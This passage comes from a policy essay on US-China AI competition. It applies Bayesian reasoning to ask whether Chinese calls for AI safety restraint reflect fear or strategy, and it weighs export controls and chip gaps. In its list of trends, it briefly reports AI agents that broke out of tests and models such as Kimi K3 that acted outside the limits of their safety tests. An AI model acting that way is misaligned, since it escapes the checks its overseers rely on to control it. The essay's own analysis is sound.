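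Both problems count against Anthropic's preferred sequence, in which the United States builds a large lead and then seeks cooperation on safety. Beijing would be relying on American promises when the United States could most easily break them, so it has more reason to bargain while the gap is small. But China's promises would be no more credible if China had taken the lead, so the argument supports American suspicion as much as Chinese suspicion.

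Patell and Guest think that uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI could ever give one country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 30% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The overall danger is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5%.

If American promises lowered the last figure to 20%, the danger would fall to 5%. That could be enough to prevent a war if China would risk one only when the danger exceeded 6%. If Chinese leaders were certain about the first two steps, the same promises would lower the danger only from 30% to 20%, still well above 6%. A rival might also wait if it expected the American advantage to be temporary.

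Washington could also make itself unable to break its word, perhaps through hardware that prevents an AI from gaining certain capabilities. Other countries would then not have to judge its intentions, but some of the methods Patell and Guest consider depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

### A danger that looks distant from Beijing

China could also be reluctant to slow down for a reason that has little to do with American motives. The leading American companies think AI may soon improve itself so fast that people lose control of the process. According to Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US*, Chinese companies are working on this too, but they believe that point is still far off because they have less computing power and are making slower progress. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, so they have little reason to slow down, and Chinese companies are trying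 to speed up to catch up.

This fits the formal models, in which a low estimate of the risk can be enough to keep a trailing power racing. If a shortage of chips makes the danger look distant to China, the export controls that keep it behind may also be making it less willing to slow down.

But American AI could threaten China long before Chinese AI became dangerous. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party probably fears a rushed American model more than anything its own companies might build, because it thinks it has those companies under control. Chan reports some movement toward this view in China. Chinese state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely, and a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration cited American incidents when he warned of "extreme loss of control".

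If Chan is right, Chinese reluctance should fade as Chinese companies get closer to automating their own research, or after another serious accident. If fear of being locked into second place is the main obstacle, neither change would help much unless the terms also improved. Both explanations could be true, and the published reactions from September don't show which matters more. Chan recommends that each government acknowledge how the other sees the risks of AI before they debate a slowdown or a treaty.

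### What this does to the hawks' argument

The American calls make it harder to infer a country's motives from its rank. In 2026 the requests to slow down came mainly from the side that was ahead, although the Chinese advisers Xue Lan and Zeng Yi had raised the idea in Washington in April. A hawk could object that companies are not states, and that the leading state refused, as the theory predicts. But the people who signed the July letter also had much to gain from winning. Many of them work with the most advanced models every day, and what they saw in that work explains their request at least as well as their rank does.

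China's response also counts against the charge that Beijing mainly wants to slow American laboratories. In September the heads of several leading American companies said they were willing to slow down, but China's foreign ministry and state press attacked the plan. If Beijing mainly wanted a slowdown, it could have welcomed the offer and objected only to the chip controls.

Hawks could reply that Beijing withheld praise to protect the plan, since Trump was already telling Americans that opposition to AI helped China, and Beijing's approval would have made the plan even harder to defend in Washington. This is possible, but hawks can't treat criticism as a sign that Beijing wanted the slowdown if they would have treated praise the same way.

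Chan's explanation supports the hawks' doubt that Beijing's calls for safety come from the fear of runaway AI that many American researchers have. But it also implies that Beijing has little interest in a general slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to win the race by arranging one.

Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is a prediction that may well be true. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress urged American officials to ask their Chinese counterparts directly whether they were open to developing ways to pace AI. The two governments' published statements from that month mention a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but do not indicate that American officials asked this question.

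## How the reading should change as the gap changes

The hawks attribute Beijing's calls for restraint to China's position in the race, so their reading should change when that position does. If China asks for safety talks because it is behind, it should lose interest as it catches up. If it asks because its leaders fear AI, it should keep asking about as often, or even more often, as it catches up. Watching how a country's requests change with the gap could therefore reveal more about its motives than any one speech, though the result depends on what kind of restraint it asks for and which gap its leaders have in mind.

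### What a call reveals at different distances

Suppose that a state is either frightened, so that it wants restraint because of what AI might do, or calculating, so that it cares only about its place in the race. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is frightened, once it has called for restraint, is

P(fear | call) = P(fear) × P(call | fear) ÷ [P(fear) × P(call | fear) + P(calculation) × P(call | calculation)].

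P(call | fear) is the chance that a frightened state would make such a call, and P(call | calculation) is the chance that a calculating state would. Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers below are made up for illustration.

If a trailing state is as likely as not to be motivated by fear, and it would call for restraint 80% of the time under either motive, its call doesn't change the odds. The chance that its motive is fear is still 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.4), or 50%.

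Near parity, a calculating state has less to gain from calling for restraint, because a limit would hold it back about as much as its rival. If a frightened state would make such a call 70% of the time and a calculating one 30%, a call raises the chance that the state is frightened from 50% to 70%. For a state that has taken the lead, the figures might be 60% and 10%, and a call would then raise that chance from 50% to about 86%.

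Silence also becomes informative as the gap closes. In the first case, it too leaves the chance of fear at 50%, but it lowers that chance to 30% near parity and to about 31% if China leads. Anyone who would be reassured by calls for restraint from China at parity should therefore worry if those calls stop.

Repeated calls for restraint add less evidence of fear than they seem to. Three independent calls near parity would raise the chance of fear to 93%, but one government's calls are not independent, because once it has decided to talk about safety, it will do so at every conference.

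The example also assumes that a calculating state loses interest in restraint as it advances. Churchill's proposed naval holiday gives reason to doubt this, because it would have preserved Britain's lead. If a calculating state in the lead had a 50% chance of proposing a freeze, instead of 10%, the same call would raise the probability that fear motivated it to only 55%.

### Four positions

What each kind of state should ask for depends on where it stands.

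| Position | A calculating state asks for | A frightened state asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind, with no hope of catching up | Almost any limit on the leader, even one that freezes the ranking | Much the same |
| Behind but closing | Access to technology, a ceiling it can reach, or a slowdown by the leader alone | A mutual pause or matched slowdown, with inspections |
| Level | A pause if it expects to fall behind, none if it expects to pull ahead | A mutual pause, with stricter inspections |
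| Ahead | A freeze that keeps its lead, or limits on its rivals | Limits that cost it some of its lead |

A state with no hope of catching up falls further behind while the race continues, so it benefits even from a freeze that leaves it second. Its sacrifices also reveal less than usual about its motives, since a state that cannot win gives up little by stopping.

A trailing state that is closing the gap would lose from a mutual pause, which would hold it in second place. In UTS's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write that Washington fears slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would leave China further behind. The two fears are compatible because each government is imagining that it slows down and the other doesn't.

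When two states are equally capable, a mutual pause is the same as a common ceiling at their current level. But a pause between similar countries is harder to police. In Gan's model, deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring one that relies mostly on copying. Between countries of equal capability, the agreement holds only if a cheater would need a lead of about seven months to win decisively. A frightened state should therefore offer more inspection as it draws level.

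The next table gives illustrative numbers for two of these requests. It starts from even odds and assumes that a frightened state would make either request 70% of the time, whatever its position.

| Position | Chance that a calculating state proposes a mutual pause | Chance of fear after that proposal | Chance that a calculating state proposes a common ceiling | Chance of fear after that proposal |
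|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 60% | 54% | 70% | 50% |
| Behind but closing | 10% | 88% | 70% | 50% |
| Level | 40% | 64% | 40% | 64% |
| Ahead | 70% | 50% | 5% | 93% |

A proposal for a common ceiling becomes better evidence of fear as the state proposing it advances. A proposal for a mutual pause is the best evidence of fear when it comes from a state that is behind but catching up, and is no evidence when it comes from the leader. So a state's calls for restraint don't always become more believable as it catches up.

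The starting odds may also change with the gap, because a government can have at least two fears about AI. Fear of a rival's AI should be strongest in a country that is far behind. Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, expressed this kind of fear in September when he warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political and ideological security, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Fear of losing control of AI should grow as a country's own models improve. A government that is catching up could move from the first fear to the second while giving much the same speeches.

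### McGuire's case for widening the gap

McGuire predicts that China will accept real limits on AI only if it falls further behind. He thinks an effective agreement is impossible as long as Beijing believes it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for breaking its word.

He sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that China then behaves well. Washington could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in the controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He calls this third option the only responsible choice.

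In his account, Chinese leaders who saw a wide and rapidly growing gap would come to see American AI as a profound threat and would want to negotiate limits on it, even modest ones. China would have little to bargain with, but it would be more likely to keep its promises, because superior American models would help Washington detect cheating and retaliate.

McGuire in effect wants to push China from the second position in the table to the first. A calculating state would be more willing to accept a freeze in that position, so his prediction makes sense even if Chinese leaders never worry about runaway AI. But a Chinese request for limits would then be poor evidence that they do worry about it. This isn't a problem for McGuire, because he relies on Beijing's fear of reprisal to make an agreement hold.

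A wide American lead would also make Washington less willing to accept limits. In both Stafford and Trager's model and Aarne and Petrie's, a leader that is confident of winning rejects the agreement. McGuire explains why China would want limits on American AI if it had no hope of catching up, but not why the United States would agree to them. The two governments might still reach a narrow deal because, as McGuire points out, neither wants terrorists to use an AI model to develop a biological weapon.

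### Whether controls can widen it

Some critics doubt that export controls can produce the lead McGuire wants. Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that three years of tightening chip controls opened no durable gap, that the gap narrowed, and that trying to preserve the lead by denying China chips may have sped up its loss. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to smuggling and to more efficient algorithms, which reduce the need for chips. Liu and Lee's *Strategic Stalemates* (2026) also questions the controls' long-term effect and notes that China responded with its own export curbs on critical minerals.

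McGuire answered this kind of criticism in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026), a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a fellow. He said the controls were always meant to hurt more over time, as each new generation of models needed more chips. By his estimate, Huawei will make at most 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and its own plans imply that the gap will grow to 17 times in two years.

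The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so the narrowing that Lawfare describes doesn't show that they failed. Chinese companies say they are short of computing power. But a lead of 18 to 24 months is a lot to expect from chip controls alone. By the rough conversion based on the Institute for Progress's estimate, an 18-month lead requires about fifty times China's compute and a 24-month lead about 170 times, even if nothing leaks to China. McGuire acknowledges that Chinese developers gain more from distillation as American models improve. His policy would therefore have to stop much of this copying as well as the chips.

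### The reply that pressure feeds fear of containment

Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the council, who wrote a book about Demis Hassabis, supported the controls in 2023 but has since changed his mind. In an interview with The Wire China in May 2026, he said that anyone on the receiving end would find it hard not to see the controls as "an act of aggression". They cover chips, chipmaking machines and even advice from people with American connections. He thinks this can only harm a dialogue on safety. On the podcast, he told McGuire that a country will not help Washington keep AI away from terrorists if Washington treats it as the enemy.

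Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in return for an agreement that kept the most dangerous models out of public circulation, but he would not drop them unilaterally.

Other supporters of dialogue reject that trade. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that safety work needs a sustained desire to solve the problem, which a half-hearted concession to another country won't produce. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also keep export controls out of the talks.

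McGuire replied on the podcast that Beijing's distrust of arms control had ruled out a joint approach from the start. He also noted that fierce rivals can still cooperate on safety. Washington and Moscow quietly worked together on code locks, which stop a thief or a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon. But the locks did not limit either country's arsenal, so this cooperation is weak evidence that pressure would make China accept limits on its AI.

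Mallaby's evidence about China is limited too. He spent eight days there and had about 30 conversations about AI, in which people raised safety without being asked. His translator warned him that elites were discussing safety but that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything except accelerate.

Chinese commentary supports his claim that pressure makes cooperation look suspect. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, published an article asking Washington not to view every part of AI governance in terms of technological containment. China-US Focus describes a Chinese view that formal cooperation on sensitive technology often carries more risk than benefit when distrust is this deep.

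McGuire and Mallaby could both be right about how pressure affects Beijing. It may increase Beijing's interest in limits on American AI while reducing its confidence that Washington would honour them. McGuire's prediction holds only if the first effect is stronger, and nobody has good evidence on that.

Events may soon provide evidence of how Beijing responds to tighter chip restrictions. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the American rule of 16 November on remote access to chips also requires licences for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and Congress may soon add more controls. If McGuire is right, Beijing should begin to offer limits on its own development once the restrictions start to have an effect. If Mallaby is right, it should become less willing to talk, or make chips a condition of talks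 again.

The first reactions fit neither prediction neatly. The day before the rule, the United States and nine partners announced an agreement to protect their AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to closed groupings but said China and the United States were still in touch about the coming summit. At that summit, Xi asked for more communication on AI safety. A few days is too short to test a theory about how governments respond to falling behind.

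### Chinese requests from 2023 to 2026

The years since ChatGPT offer a longer but messier test, because the gap in test scores shrank considerably while China was making its requests.

| Period | Gap in test scores | What China asked for or did | What else was changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Wide | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chatbots became popular; first AI safety summit |
| 2024 | Narrowing | Complaints about chip controls; understanding on nuclear weapons | Washington tightened its chip controls |
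| 2025 | Close to zero at first, then a few percent | A counterpart to Western AI safety institutes; action plan; proposed world organisation | Trump replaced Biden and opposed regulation |
| 2026 | Small on some tests, large on others | Xi's warning about loss of control; dialogue; incident channel | Mythos, AI agents that broke out of tests, trade truce, new chip rules |

China spoke more specifically about safety as it caught up, contrary to the simplest version of the hawks' argument. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that China began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. In February a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in Paris, which gave China a way to discuss frontier risks outside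 the UN, its usual forum.

The association's timing is weaker evidence than it seems. DeepSeek's success a few weeks earlier can hardly have caused it, because the association came out of years of work by Chinese scientists and advisers, some of whom had worried about AI since the late 2010s. Its main job is to represent China abroad. As of June 2025, it had no apparent role in testing Chinese models and placed no binding requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and his co-authors think that its leading experts are genuinely concerned about AI, but that the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions.

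Proposing cooperation also carried little risk in 2025. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, wrote in April that the Trump administration had not indicated whether it would continue the AI talks begun under Biden. A government that expects its proposal to be refused is unlikely to have to follow through on it.

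Prestige therefore belongs in the calculation as a third motive, alongside fear and the wish to slow the leader. Suppose each motive starts with a probability of one in three, and that growing talk of safety as the gap narrows is 60% likely under fear, 60% likely under prestige and 20% likely under the wish to slow the leader. The probability of the wish to slow the leader then falls to 14%, while fear and prestige each rise to only 43%. On these invented numbers, the record is evidence against the hawks' explanation, but only weak evidence that Chinese leaders are afraid.

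China has not formally proposed a mutual pause, and that is also evidence about its motives. When a state is closing the gap, this is the request that would best distinguish fear from calculation. The illustrative table assumes that a frightened state in that position would propose a pause 70% of the time and a calculating state 10%. On those figures, the lack of a proposal would lower the chance that China is frightened from 50% to 25%. But 70% is probably too high for a government that expects Washington to refuse and fears being locked into second place. If the figure were 30%, the chance would fall only to about 44%.

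Several other things changed over the same period, and each could explain the growing attention to safety without any help from the gap:

- Models became more dangerous as they went from answering questions to acting on their own. Chinese research followed, and the monthly number of papers on frontier AI safety grew by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures in Catherine Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), a Bloomberg column carried by Jewish World Review.
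- Accidents happened, including one close to home. Besides the American cases, German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the intended limits of their safety tests in 2026.
- American policy changed direction more than once. The Trump administration began by opposing regulation, then in June 2026 restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes. That gave Beijing a new reason to discuss AI with Washington, whether it cared about safety or access.
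- The two governments were also trying to get along. Their meetings in 2026 extended a trade truce to January 2027, according to The Straits Times, and AI safety may have been a convenient subject for two leaders who wanted to show progress.

Nobody can isolate the effect of the gap from four years of evidence in which so much else changed. A better test would be a period in which the gap changed and little else did. The wider gap that Artificial Analysis measured in late November 2026 might have marked the start of such a period, but the US government tightened its chip rules the same month.

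### Which gap counts

The test also assumes that China has one position in the race, when it could plausibly claim several. China is close behind on public tests of AI models, but it is far behind in computing power and, if McGuire's figures for Huawei are right, falling further behind. GZERO Media considers China ahead in open models, power generation and the use of AI in government and industry.

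Computing power matters most for whether an agreement would hold, because it determines how quickly a secret programme could catch up. McGuire says on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the figure to watch is total computing power, the quality of a country's chips multiplied by their number. Test scores give a better idea of what a model could do to a rival's computer networks today. Mallaby argues on the podcast that a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly each country puts AI to use. McGuire agrees that the speed of adoption matters, but thinks faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months.

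Beijing's motives depend on how large Chinese leaders believe the gap is and how they expect it to change. If they think they are catching up, they can be expected to resist a mutual pause, even if outside analysts are sure they are falling behind.

There is some evidence about what people in China believe. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published in November by the state-run Global Times, cited Stanford's figure of a 2.7% American advantage. It also quoted Chen Jing of a Beijing research institute, who said the United States leads in advanced chips, foundation models and capital, while China has a large market and many uses for AI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told Mallaby that combining many weaker chips in a data centre could make up for a shortage of the best ones. McGuire accepts that the engineering could work but doubts that China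 can make enough chips for it.

None of these is a statement by China's top leaders, and all could serve other purposes. A state newspaper has reason to make the gap look small, and a chipmaker under sanctions has reason to sound confident. Complaints about a shortage of computing power may be partly meant to get controls lifted.

Chinese leaders' beliefs about the gap matter especially for McGuire's policy, which works only if they lose hope of catching up. Export controls could widen the gap in computing power for years while distillation kept Chinese models close to American ones on public tests. Leaders who watched the test scores would still think they were catching up and would keep refusing limits. American companies add to the problem when they keep their best models in-house, because Beijing then cannot see how far ahead those models are.

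Talks could help each side learn what the other believes. Sheehan thinks experienced officials can often tell during a dialogue whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger and worked on safeguards. Serious work is harder to fake in a dialogue than in a speech, at least if the participants are technical experts. But talks would still not show what the leaders who sent them believe, or whether those leaders would accept second place to reduce the danger.
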